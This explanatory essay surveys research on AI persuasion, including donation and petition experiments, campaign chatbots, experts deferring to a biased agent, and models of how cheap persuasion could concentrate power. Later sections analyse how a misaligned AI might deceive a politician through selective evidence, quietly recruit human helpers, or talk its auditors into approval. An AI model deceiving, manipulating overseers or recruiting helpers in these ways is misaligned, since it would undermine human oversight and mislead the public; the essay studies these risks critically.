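Changing someone's opinion does not give a persuader that person's money or labour. In the fourth experiment of the expert study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers already knew the charity, as their firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023.

People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Nobody could give more than £1, so those extra donors can account for at most 6 of the 14.7 pence, and the rest must have come from larger gifts.

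The lead is large, but the task was easy because donors gave up at most £1, which the researchers had given them. Canvassers normally have to persuade strangers to give their own money, and often far more of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can produce compliance, not only agreement, but much weaker evidence that it can persuade people to make larger sacrifices.

It is also unclear whether the AI raised more money by giving more facts. In the petition experiments, where effects on attitudes and on signing were almost unrelated, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned. In the first experiment, conversations that taught people more also changed their attitudes more (r = 0.87), but did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15). In the second, letting the AI mix several techniques raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for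 getting people to plan when and how they would act and 16.2 for giving facts about the issue.

In the charity experiment, the researchers had the AI explain what an individual donation would achieve, which is narrower than general information about the cause. Afterwards, people rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, with the largest leads on helping them plan what to do and leading them step by step towards a commitment. These ratings may be unreliable, because people who had just decided to give could have thought well of everything their partner did. If opinions and actions respond to different things, a chatbot tuned to win arguments could be a mediocre fundraiser, or the reverse.

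### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all their participants again. From the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the policies they had discussed, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

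Earlier studies had followed people for a shorter time. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Rand told AFP that about a third remained in the American election study. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, almost nothing would be left after ten. The expert study still found about 14%, which suggests that opinions slip back quickly at first and then much more slowly. (The studies used different models and issues, so this is only a rough comparison.)

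A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes. The effect's persistence also makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for ten months. It is unknown whether further conversations would renew the effect, strengthen it or start to annoy people.

About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. By then, neither the AI's effect on donations nor the canvassers' was distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting difference is still possible.

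This hardly matters for a one-off gift, because the charity keeps what people gave on the day. It matters much more to someone who wants followers, because a persuader who relied on such conversations would have to keep repeating them.

### Paid volunteers, typing to strangers

The people being persuaded had signed up for paid surveys, at about £12 an hour. They could end a policy conversation after two exchanges but typically went on for six, so most were probably not just waiting for it to end. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation might react differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over outside them.

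All the contests between AI and experts were in writing, which suits AI. A canvasser on a doorstep can use her voice and face, and can see when someone is losing interest. These advantages may be small, because earlier research found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text. AI can also talk, and in the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people's opinions shifted even when the researchers had not told the AI to persuade anyone, though the AI was not competing with human speakers.

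Other kinds of expert might also do better than the ones who took part. Hackenburg and colleagues mention salespeople, negotiators and politicians. They also note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, whereas much real persuasion happens between people who know each other. The volunteers who sold war bonds were often neighbours or workmates, and Kate Smith's listeners had trusted her for years. A canvasser typing to a stranger had none of these advantages.

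## From one conversation to a whole population

A persuader who wants to move a whole population has to win people's attention before trying to change their minds. Most people ignore messages they did not ask for. Only some of those who respond change their minds, and many of these later drift back or listen to a rival. Each step loses people, so the total is a product:

lasting changes = people contacted × share who engage × share of those who change × share of changes that last × share that rivals do not undo

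Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 2% of them, or 20,000, have a conversation with its chatbot. If 5% of those people switch to the campaign's candidate, it gains 1,000 supporters. If only 14% of those switches last, it keeps 140. If a rival then wins back half of them, 70 remain.

These inputs are made up except the 14%, which is roughly the share of AI's effect on policy opinions that remained after ten months. That figure is only an approximate fit, because it describes an average shift in opinion rather than the share of converts who stay converted.

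An election campaign may not need people to stay persuaded for long. If it sent its messages the day before the vote, it might keep nearly all of the 1,000 converts. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 44 switches would have reversed Lyndon Johnson's 87-vote win in 1948. But few elections are that close, and someone who wants followers rather than votes needs people to stay persuaded.

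### Why attention matters most

Doubling any one factor doubles the total, so the factor with the most room to grow matters most. In the example, before rivals respond, that factor is the share of people who engage.

| What changes in the example | Lasting changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 |
| The chatbot persuades 10% of the people it talks with, instead of 5% | 280 |
| None of the changes fade | 1,000 |
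| The chatbot persuades everyone it talks with | 2,800 |
| Everyone the campaign contacts talks with the chatbot | 7,000 |

A chatbot that could convert everyone it talked with would have less than half the overall effect of an ordinary chatbot that everyone talked with.

This somewhat overstates the value of attention. People who answer a campaign's text are probably more open to the campaign than people who delete it, so the 5% would fall if everyone took part. Still, AI's lead over skilled people looks small compared with these numbers. AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. If the share of converts rose in the same proportion, replacing debaters with AI would increase a campaign's lasting changes from 140 to about 220.

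Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, noting that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is to each of them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate receiving a message from accepting it. AI makes it cheaper to get people to accept a message but does much less to help the message reach them, which helps explain why they found only a modest saving over traditional campaigning. *Believe Me* argues that access to the technology matters less than access to the "last mile" that connects individuals to information.

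### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns tried roughly what the example describes. Javaid (2026), in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, reported on bots that campaigns had taught to sound like the candidate. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts this way, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million texts and got more than 35,000 conversations (about 1.2%).

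Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. If that holds for all of the firm's conversations, one or two people stayed that long per thousand texts. An hour of texting can include long gaps, so it may take much less attention than an hour on the telephone. The figures come from a firm that sells the service, and they don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

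The campaigns may have gained more from what the chatbots learned. Convos, which supplies the technology, gives each voter a score from 0, for someone who despises the candidate, to 100, for someone ready to work for the campaign. Campaigns can then send a person to ask the high scorers for help. A chatbot that holds thousands of conversations a day could therefore be good at finding willing helpers even if it converts hardly anyone. (Parsi used the scores the other way round and telephoned voters who strongly disagreed with him.)

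People also tell these chatbots a lot about themselves. Santalucia described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, wrote about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. The bot had introduced itself as a digital assistant. Campaigns can receive full transcripts, which a persuader could use in later appeals.

### Tadepalli's case that AI persuasion is missing

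Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use a persuader better than the best humans, the results ought to be visible. He looked for them in elections and on social media and found almost nothing.

His largest piece of evidence is the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

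This is good evidence that AI did not transform the election, but weak evidence about smaller effects. If 1,000 people in every million had switched sides, the margin would have moved by 0.2 points, too little to notice beside a polling error of four points. An AI-generated advertisement also can't answer a voter's objections, so we can't infer much from its failure about chatbots that can. Tadepalli does mention Parsi's low response rate, which is more relevant because it comes from conversations.

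He also considers foreign influence operations. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

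Those results are less reassuring than they seem. OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones, and the first report predates the models that beat champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations, though the use of such conversations does not establish that they have changed anyone's mind.

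In Tadepalli's last example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found several hundred fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject, and he is probably right. But fake accounts can make an opinion look common, and Hume's argument about rulers implies that people act partly on what they think others believe. Such a campaign could therefore have some effect even if no individual post persuades anyone.

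### Why ability may not become influence

Tadepalli attributes the gap to experiments being persuasion on "easy mode". Participants agree to a long conversation, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

Simon reached a similar conclusion two months earlier. He accepts that AI can persuade, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, including when people use it for good purposes, such as helping smokers quit.

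The evidence for Simon's first bottleneck is strong. In the midterms, at least 98% of the people the campaigns texted never had a conversation. The evidence for the second is less clear. Chatbots moved opinions about British policies much further than they moved voters in the American presidential election. People may give up an opinion about a policy more easily than loyalty to a party.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI may not be able to reach its intended audience at all, because messaging services and websites increasingly ask users to prove who they are. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of these researchers work, also describes AI's persuasive effect outside experiments as uncertain.

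### Influence that nobody notices

The main reply to Tadepalli is that successful AI persuasion might be hard to see. *When the bots came to debate* describes a covert experiment in which researchers had AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit debating forum for four months. The forum's users pride themselves on critical thinking, yet none of them noticed. The bots did well even without personal information about the people they were answering. Giving them details such as age, location and political leaning raised their success rate only from 17% to 18%.

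This weakens one of Tadepalli's arguments, that he sees many bots online but no sign that they persuade anyone. He may have read other posts without realising that a bot wrote them. The experiment also avoided Simon's first bottleneck, because people come to a debating forum to argue.

But failing to detect accounts is different from failing to detect their effects. Anyone who explains every missing effect as hidden influence is making a claim that no evidence could disprove. A campaign could test whether its messages had an effect by withholding them from a random group of voters, then surveying both groups after the election.

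Gradual influence is harder to test. If a popular assistant shifted all its users' opinions by one point a year, there would be no unaffected users to compare them with, and people who avoid assistants differ from users in many other ways. The drift would probably look like an ordinary change in public opinion, and only the supplier could run a proper experiment.

### When the voter starts the conversation

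Getting people's attention is much less of a limit on persuasion when they seek out the persuader. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), graphic designer Adam Johnson spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, which he already used to plan meals and look for work. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, which is roughly one adult in five.

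Suppose that half of the million people in the first example use the same assistant. Once a month, it changes the choice of 0.5% of them, only a tenth of the share that the campaign chatbot converted. If 40% of the changes survive from each month to the next, roughly as in the earlier experiments, the share of users whose choice has changed settles at

0.5% ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83%

just after each monthly conversation. That is about 4,200 people, falling to about 1,700 before the next conversation. A persuader a tenth as effective therefore holds between 12 and 30 times as many people as the campaign did.

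The calculation assumes that each month's effect adds to what remains of the last. Nobody has tested this. People might get tired of the subject, or those easiest to persuade might all change their minds in the first month. The calculation also assumes that rivals do nothing, although it is hard for them to answer private conversations they never see.

An assistant could favour one side because its supplier trained it to, or because it picked up a bias from its training text. Campaigns are also trying to influence what chatbots tell voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transport board who found that chatbots did not recognise his race as real. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia, so that chatbots would have information about the race. This helped voters, but another candidate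 might use the same technique to get chatbots to repeat a misleading story.

An assistant can also affect an election without changing anyone's mind, by mistakenly giving voters wrong information that keeps them from voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when researchers tested seven chatbots in October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic objected that part of the testing may have bypassed some of Claude's safeguards, though the researchers said they got similar results through Claude's ordinary website.

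### Experts who followed a coin flip

A trial with professional analysts gives some idea of how far people follow an assistant they work with. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts delegate routine work but still make the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 analysts to study some data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy.

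The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were also much more likely to abandon their position if the agent favoured the other option.

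A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's four earlier preferences predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the steps that led to it, where the analysts may have been less wary.

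When Herdagdelen and colleagues later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

This effect is far larger than the shifts in political opinion, but the task made it easy to defer to the agent because both options were reasonable and the analysts had little reason to care which one was chosen. Some may have complied just to finish the work, without changing their beliefs. The trial is strong evidence that an assistant can settle close calls, but it does not show that one could get experts to accept something false or make people vote against their party.

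Questioning the assistant may not solve the problem. MIT Sloan describes professionals who challenged a language model's analysis, and the model responded with more persuasion. It supported its original conclusion with precise-looking figures, agreed warmly with their comments, and used "we" as though they were partners.

### Two meanings of superhuman

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put "Superpersuasion" in the title of the issue that covered the AI victory over champion debaters. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that very many people would fall for extremely persuasive superintelligences, and that he might too.

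Musk seems to worry that AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. That would go far beyond AI's present lead over experts, which doesn't imply that such an ability is close, or even possible.

One reason for doubt is that the best-understood source of AI's advantage, the number of checkable claims it makes, has diminishing returns. When researchers slowed the AI down, it went from 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12 and became 4.2 points less persuasive. If the missing claims explain the whole loss, each doubling in the number of claims is worth about 2.6 points. To go from 13 points to 26, the AI would need five more doublings, or about 1,200 claims, which is more than anyone could read in a conversation of around 14 minutes. A much stronger persuader would have to work some other way, such as through trust built over years.

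Another argument is that evolution may have brought both human persuasion and human resistance to it close to their limits. People have lived by persuading each other for a very long time, and those who believed everything they heard probably did badly. Human arithmetic, by contrast, was never very good. The results against debaters show that there was at least some room for improvement over the best people, but not how much.

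Cult members have given up their savings, their families and even their lives, and people who expect extreme persuasion sometimes cite them as examples. But cult leaders usually rely on isolation and group pressure as well as words, and only a small minority of people stay. Bribery and blackmail are payment and coercion, and the experiments with chatbots did not test them. Some people also count these as superhuman persuasion, and under that definition it is much easier to believe that an AI could sway almost anyone.

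*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* defends a position between the two. The essay imagines a politician whose AI adviser has repeatedly been right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. One day the adviser suggests that a long-serving human aide is secretly disloyal. It provides evidence over several weeks, and when the politician asks for counterarguments, it gives only the weakest ones. On this view, the AI persuades through its track record rather than through salesmanship. Believing it has nearly always turned out well, so the politician has no particular reason to check this claim more carefully than the others.

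The essay claims only that such an AI could get most people to believe something "slightly crazy", and accepts that the AI could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. This is much weaker than being able to convince people of almost anything, but convincing them of a false charge against one aide could be enough to change a government's policy.

The essay argues that the lie could survive attempts by the aide or others to expose it, because the AI may also decide which messages the politician sees, and because people often keep false beliefs for years while others try to correct them. A rival AI might do better, but only if it had both the motive and the opportunity to intervene. Officials who distrusted their advisers would also work more slowly than more trusting colleagues, and might lose out to them.

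These replies depend on the essay's pessimistic assumptions that the AI is trying hard to deceive people and that different AI systems will cooperate in doing so. The essay also assumes that the AI controls much of what reaches the politician, who in reality has met the aide many times and can talk to him without a computer. The trial with analysts supports the part about trust, since the analysts followed their agent without much noticing it, but it is weaker evidence about an accusation that a politician has strong reasons to doubt.

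### The difficulty of choosing the right facts

A mathematical result might seem to limit how persuasive anyone could become. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a persuader who has a collection of true facts and wants a listener to believe a claim E. The listener applies the rules of probability to whatever the persuader reports. The persuader needs to know whether some selection R of the facts satisfies

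π(E | R) ≥ p

where π(E | R) is how probable the listener thinks E is after hearing R, and p is the level of belief that the persuader needs.

Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that we can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but most computer scientists believe no method can quickly find one that works in every case.

The difficulty arises because the significance of each fact depends on the others. For example, a prosecutor might want to convince a jury that a defendant is guilty. Each fact she presents rules out several innocent explanations, but also one way the defendant could have committed the crime. One minor innocent explanation survives whatever she says, so each way of committing the crime that she rules out makes the jury a little less sure of guilt. She therefore wants to rule out all the other innocent explanations with as few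 facts as possible. Computer scientists call this set cover, a classic NP-complete problem.

(The published proof uses a different problem, exact cover, and seems to contain a mistake. It treats a group of sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. In the case it constructs, the persuader can do as well as possible just by reporting every fact. The theorem still holds when p is below certainty, because set cover translates into the persuader's problem in the way the prosecutor's case suggests.)

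The theorem is about the worst case, and many cases are easy. If each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader wants people to think the average is high, she can report the highest ones. Small problems are also easy, since twenty facts allow only about a million selections and a computer can check them all. A hundred facts allow about 10³⁰, which is too many to check, but a persuader can usually settle for a good selection instead of the best one.

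The theorem limits human persuaders as much as AI. Wojtowicz uses it to explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many skilled people. If finding a persuasive case takes a lot of thought and recognising one takes little, anything that makes thinking easier should make persuasion easier too. The British experiments already exploited this crudely by having a chatbot draft a dozen replies and sending the most promising one.

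For some listeners and claims, no selection of true facts will work, however long the persuader searches. This seems a more serious obstacle to moving almost anyone to almost anything than the difficulty of the search. But this limit protects only people who reason well about accurate information. The theorem doesn't cover lies, or persuasion through affection or fear. A real persuader also has to guess how the listener will react, since nobody can look up another person's π.

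### Whether a slight edge would be enough

An AI system with aims of its own might need to persuade very few people. It could need them to do things it couldn't do itself, such as sign a contract, work in a laboratory or speak for it in a meeting. A popular assistant talks with hundreds of millions of people, so if one in 100,000 were willing to help, it would have thousands of helpers. Each might do something small that seemed reasonable. The AI could also act as a trusted go-between for people who would never have worked together otherwise. If this argument is right, an AI only slightly more persuasive than a charismatic human would be dangerous, because no human has ever been able to look for followers on that scale.

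History offers some support. Political and religious leaders with ordinary human abilities have sometimes gained enormous power, and most of them started with a few devoted followers. An AI could try many promising people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It could also wait years for a crisis in which people were looking for someone to follow.

But willing helpers may not be useful ones. The people most likely to devote themselves to a chatbot may be lonely or unwell, and few of them will control anything an AI would want. Few people hold important positions, so an AI would again face the problem of reaching particular people. Helpers also have their own aims, as La Boétie's tyrants discovered. And leaders who rose to power usually had the luck of a collapsing state or a lost war.

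Recruitment on a large scale is also hard to keep secret. If each person the AI approaches has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it after n approaches is 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 1% after 500 approaches. A persuader could lower the risk by asking only for things that seem innocent, but this would limit what the helpers could do. Until machines can do most of the work people do, an AI that gained power would still depend on the continuing compliance of a great many people who had never agreed to help it.

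The argument is stronger for a small audience that has to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems, whom an AI with the wrong aims might try to influence. Auditors can't ignore the system the way voters can ignore a text message, so the effect of each conversation matters more than reach or engagement. If five auditors must all approve a system, and it has an independent 50% chance of persuading each one, it would persuade all five about 3% of the time. With a 60% chance for each, that would rise to about 8%. Both figures could be higher in practice, because an argument that convinces one auditor may well convince the others.

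## Whether cheap persuasion would concentrate power or spread it

Cheap persuasion could help a dictator or a village charity, so it need not make power more concentrated. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Persuasion brings in money, labour, votes or other resources.
2. Some actors have much better persuasion than others.
3. They can use what they gain to persuade more people.
4. Rivals and institutions do not cancel out their gains.

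The argument holds only if all four are true at once. If everyone could persuade equally well, each side might win back what the other had gained. Without reinvestment, a good persuader might win one election or one round of donations, but her share of power would not keep growing.

### What a conversation can bring in

AI has already persuaded people to give money and sign petitions, which is some direct evidence that persuasion brings in resources. The main objection is that people gave up very little. In the donation experiment they could give at most £1, whereas the firm whose canvassers took part had raised about £36.50 per donor from 22,583 donors to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's persuasiveness may differ for large or recurring donations and for votes.

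The monasteries' land is stronger evidence, but they took centuries to acquire it, and the Church had an organisation that could keep what it received. The premise seems true of persuasion in general, but it is much less clear how much a chatbot could bring in without such an organisation.

### Users and suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe how AI could concentrate power in two groups, the users with the best access to it and its suppliers. Companies, campaigns and governments already spend heavily on influencing people, and they may be able to get and use the best systems first. Because AI beat experts as well as ordinary people at persuasion, they could use it to replace the professional persuaders in their text campaigns, not just to assist them.

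However, the best models may not be much more persuasive than the next best. In the earlier British experiments, training models with much more computing power made them only a little more persuasive, and a model small enough to run on a laptop could match an older version of GPT-4o. As long as anyone can buy access to good models, rich users probably gain more from reaching more people than from having a better model.

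Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects larger gaps. She told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that the best models will not be public, and that governments and large technology companies have data that nobody else can match. Data about persuasion could be especially valuable. The UK AI Security Institute does not let Hackenburg and colleagues publish most of their transcripts, partly because developers could use conversations labelled with their effects to train more persuasive models. A company that had millions of such conversations and measured their effects would have much more data to train on.

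Even when access is otherwise equal, a supplier can tilt a contest without talking to voters itself, because it can choose which positions its models will argue for. Suppose that two opposing campaigns each have one conversation with every voter, and that the net effect is the difference between their effects. If both use the same AI, the effects cancel out. If the supplier refuses to serve one side and that side hires elite debaters instead, the other side gains about 4.6 points. If the refused side has nobody to send, the other side gains about 13 points.

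A supplier that openly refused to serve a popular cause would lose customers to its competitors. It could more safely let both sides use its model but make the model slightly worse at arguing for one of them, because that side might never notice. Competition would also be a weaker safeguard if all the leading suppliers refused to argue for the same positions, whether because of a law or because they had similar views.

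People may discount what an AI says when they think it is biased. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that ChatGPT's users expect it to be impartial about OpenAI. The experiment with warnings about ChatGPT's political bias gives her some support, because the warning made the chatbot less persuasive, but most of its effect remained. Hadshar replied that people could also have dismissed everything they read on the internet, but they learned to trust some of it. She also expects so much new information that journalists and judges will have to use AI to filter it, whether or not they trust the AI.

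The supplier route seems more worrying than the other, because making AI cheaper or more widely available does not remove it. There is less evidence that suppliers would use this power on purpose. Hadshar cites the chatbot Grok as an overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda.

### The case that cheap persuasion spreads power

Hackenburg and colleagues also explain how persuasive AI could spread power. For example, by removing the need to hire skilled people, it could help small charities and grassroots activists compete better with established, well-funded rivals.

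Suppose a large charity can talk with a million people and a small one with 10,000. The large charity uses professional canvassers, who move opinions by 6.9 points, and the small one uses volunteers who are as persuasive as ordinary survey participants, at 4.7 points. The small charity then accounts for about 0.7% of their combined effect. If both switch to the same AI, its share rises by nearly half, to 1%, but the large charity still reaches a hundred times as many people.

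The small charity would gain much more if it were short of volunteers rather than listeners. If 200,000 people were already happy to talk with it, a chatbot could talk with all of them, and the charity's share would rise to about 17%. So cheap persuasion helps most when a group lacks the staff to answer everyone who already wants to hear from it. Where attention is scarce, it mainly helps those who can buy attention or who control the places where people spend their time.

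AI persuasion could instead leave citizens better informed, since it seems to work by giving people a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it should be compared with whatever people would otherwise have heard. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so even an imperfect AI could be an improvement, unless its claims were less accurate than what it replaced or it made more of them than people could absorb.

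They also cite a study by Luettgau and others, which found that conversations with AI increase political knowledge about as much as people's own internet searches do. If so, the benefit goes mainly to people who would not have searched on their own.

Being better informed does not necessarily make people more powerful, though. Someone who hears 37 true claims from one side knows more but has still heard only that side. The benefit seems much more secure when people can easily ask a different supplier's system for the opposing case.

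### Reinvesting the gains

Cheap persuasion concentrates money through reinvestment only if it gives some persuaders a better return than others. Suppose two movements each start with £1,000 and spend everything they raise on further appeals. One raises £1.20 for every pound it spends and the other raises £1.10. After ten rounds, the better fundraiser has 70% of their combined money, and after 25 rounds it has 90%. If both raised £1.20, or both raised £2, they would stay equal.

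Returns also have to stay high as a movement grows, which seems unlikely. The keenest donors will probably give first. The better fundraiser runs out of them sooner and has to approach less interested people, so its return might fall to £1.10 or lower while its rival is still finding willing donors.

The return might not even cover the cost. Participants in the donation experiment earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost about £2, and the AI's extra donations came to 21 pence. A fundraiser who had to pay that much for attention would get back about 11 pence per pound and have to stop. (The £1 limit on gifts makes this comparison harsh, and real campaigns can often get attention more cheaply.)

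Other gains are harder to compare. A persuader can reuse a list of supporters or what she has learned from past conversations, but trust and favours may run out, as Lyndon Johnson feared his own influence would.

Hadshar describes buying AI labour as a faster way to turn money into power. A billionaire today can hire only so many people, and those people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and become harder to coordinate as their numbers grow. With capable enough AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI. Hadshar expects this to create a much stronger feedback loop between wealth and power than exists now.

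If she is right, a concentration of power is more plausible, but persuasion would play a smaller part in it, because someone who can buy workers that never refuse has less need to persuade anyone to work.

### Majority rule with one elite

Elections should hinder a persuader, because she has to win over a majority while others argue against her. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models what a governing elite would do if changing public opinion became cheap. It counts schooling, subsidies and even coercion as ways to change opinion, so its "persuasion" is broader than communication.

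In each period of the model, the government has to choose between two policies, such as an open border and a closed one. Chance determines which of them the elite wants. The elite learns this, then decides how far to shift public opinion, and then the majority gets its way. If opinion is split exactly 50–50, the elite can choose. Its payoff for the period is

payoff = H × (1 if the elite gets the policy it wants, 0 if not) − c(p′ − p)

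where H is the value of getting its way, p is the share of the public that supports an open border at the start, p′ is the share after the elite has shifted opinion, and c is the cost of the shift. The cost rises more and more steeply with distance, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. The elite also cares about later periods, and opinion stays where the elite leaves it.

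For example, suppose winning one decision is worth H = 1, and moving opinion from p to p′ costs 25 × (p′ − p)². Moving opinion by 10 percentage points then costs 0.25, and moving it by 20 points costs 1, the full value of winning the decision.

Suppose that 40% of the public support an open border and the elite wants a closed one this year, so it already has the majority it needs. But there is a 50% chance that it will want an open border next year, the last year in this example. If it waits, it may have to pay 0.25 to raise support for an open border to 50%, so its expected cost is 0.125. If it raises support to about 43.3% now, it pays 0.028 this year and expects to pay 0.056 next year, or about 0.083 in total. The elite therefore pays to weaken a majority that currently agrees with it.

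Kunievsky proved that once the public is evenly divided, a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from that split, however many periods there are. The elite then gets the policy it wants every time, even though majority rule still operates.

Kunievsky also concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the movement towards an even split, which is partly right. In the example, a lower price does not change the 3.3-point step, because it reduces this year's cost and next year's in the same proportion. Kunievsky's proof holds the value of future opinion fixed, although that value also depends on the price. A lower price does make the elite willing to break up larger majorities. If the price falls by three quarters, the elite will pay to move opinion by up to 40 points, instead of 20, to win a single decision. In Kunievsky's numerical results too, cheaper persuasion led the elite to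 intervene across a much wider range of starting opinions, so a near-consensus may protect the public only while persuasion is expensive.

### Two elites taking turns

Kunievsky then added a second elite. The two take turns in office and always want opposite policies, and only the one in office can shift opinion. This makes an evenly divided public risky for the first elite, because its rival could take office and get the policy it wants without having to shift opinion at all.

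Suppose the first elite governs this year and the second next year, with the same costs as before. The first elite wants an open border, which has 60% support. If it leaves opinion alone and the second elite wants the border closed next year, the second will pay 0.25 to bring support down to 50%. If support were at 70%, the second would have to pay 1 to get a closed border worth 1, so it would not try.

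The first elite gives up 0.25 to raise support from 60% to 70%. Deterring its rival is worth 0.5 to it, because there is a 50% chance that it will still want an open border next year. If its wishes change, the large majority helps the rival instead. The elite therefore makes the public more united. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock".

Whether this is worthwhile depends on k, the price of persuasion, in the formula k × (p′ − p)².

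| Price of persuasion (k) | Support that deters the rival | Cost of getting there from 60% | Worth it for a gain of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0 | Already there |
| 25 | 70% | 0.25 | Yes |
| 16 | 75% | 0.36 | Yes |
| 4 | 100% | 0.64 | No |
| 1 | No level is enough | – | No |

As persuasion gets cheaper, the first elite needs a larger majority to deter its rival. If the cost parameter k is below 4, the rival would split even a unanimous public. Kunievsky solved the model numerically for 600 periods and found that the public could stay united when persuasion was expensive but became evenly split when it was very cheap. In the very cheap case, neither elite could stop the other from reversing its changes to public opinion, so each preferred a public that was easy to move.

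Rivals may not simply cancel each other out, because when persuasion is very cheap, whichever elite is in office gets its way. The two elites limit each other by taking turns in office, but public opinion limits neither of them. Power could therefore be balanced between the elites while everyone else has less of it than before.

### What drives these results

A single elite divides the public only because it is unsure which policy it will want later. A party that always wanted a closed border would have no reason to weaken a majority that supported one. Kunievsky notes that better forecasting could have a similar effect, because an elite that already wants the policy it expects to keep wanting has less reason to keep the public divided. AI could therefore make dividing the public cheaper but, by improving forecasts, also less useful.

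The steeply rising cost of shifting opinion also matters. If each point of opinion cost the same, the elite in the example would wait until it needed the votes, because moving early would mean paying for a shift it might never need.

The assumption that opinion lasts is harder to defend, because in experiments most of AI's effect on opinions faded within a year. If opinion reverted that quickly, an elite would waste most of what it spent on preparing for next year or deterring a rival. Schooling might have longer-lasting effects, but AI has not made it nearly as cheap as conversation.

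Kunievsky also lets only the elite in office shift opinion, whereas real rivals argue at the same time. His elites alternate in office on a fixed schedule whatever the public thinks, so the model can't be used to study whether persuasion would help a government stay in power, which may be what a real government would most want from it.

"Polarization" in this model also means only an even split in opinion. Two halves of the public could disagree mildly about a border without disliking each other. The pull is towards the level of support at which policy changes, so if an open border required two-thirds support, the pull would be towards two thirds.

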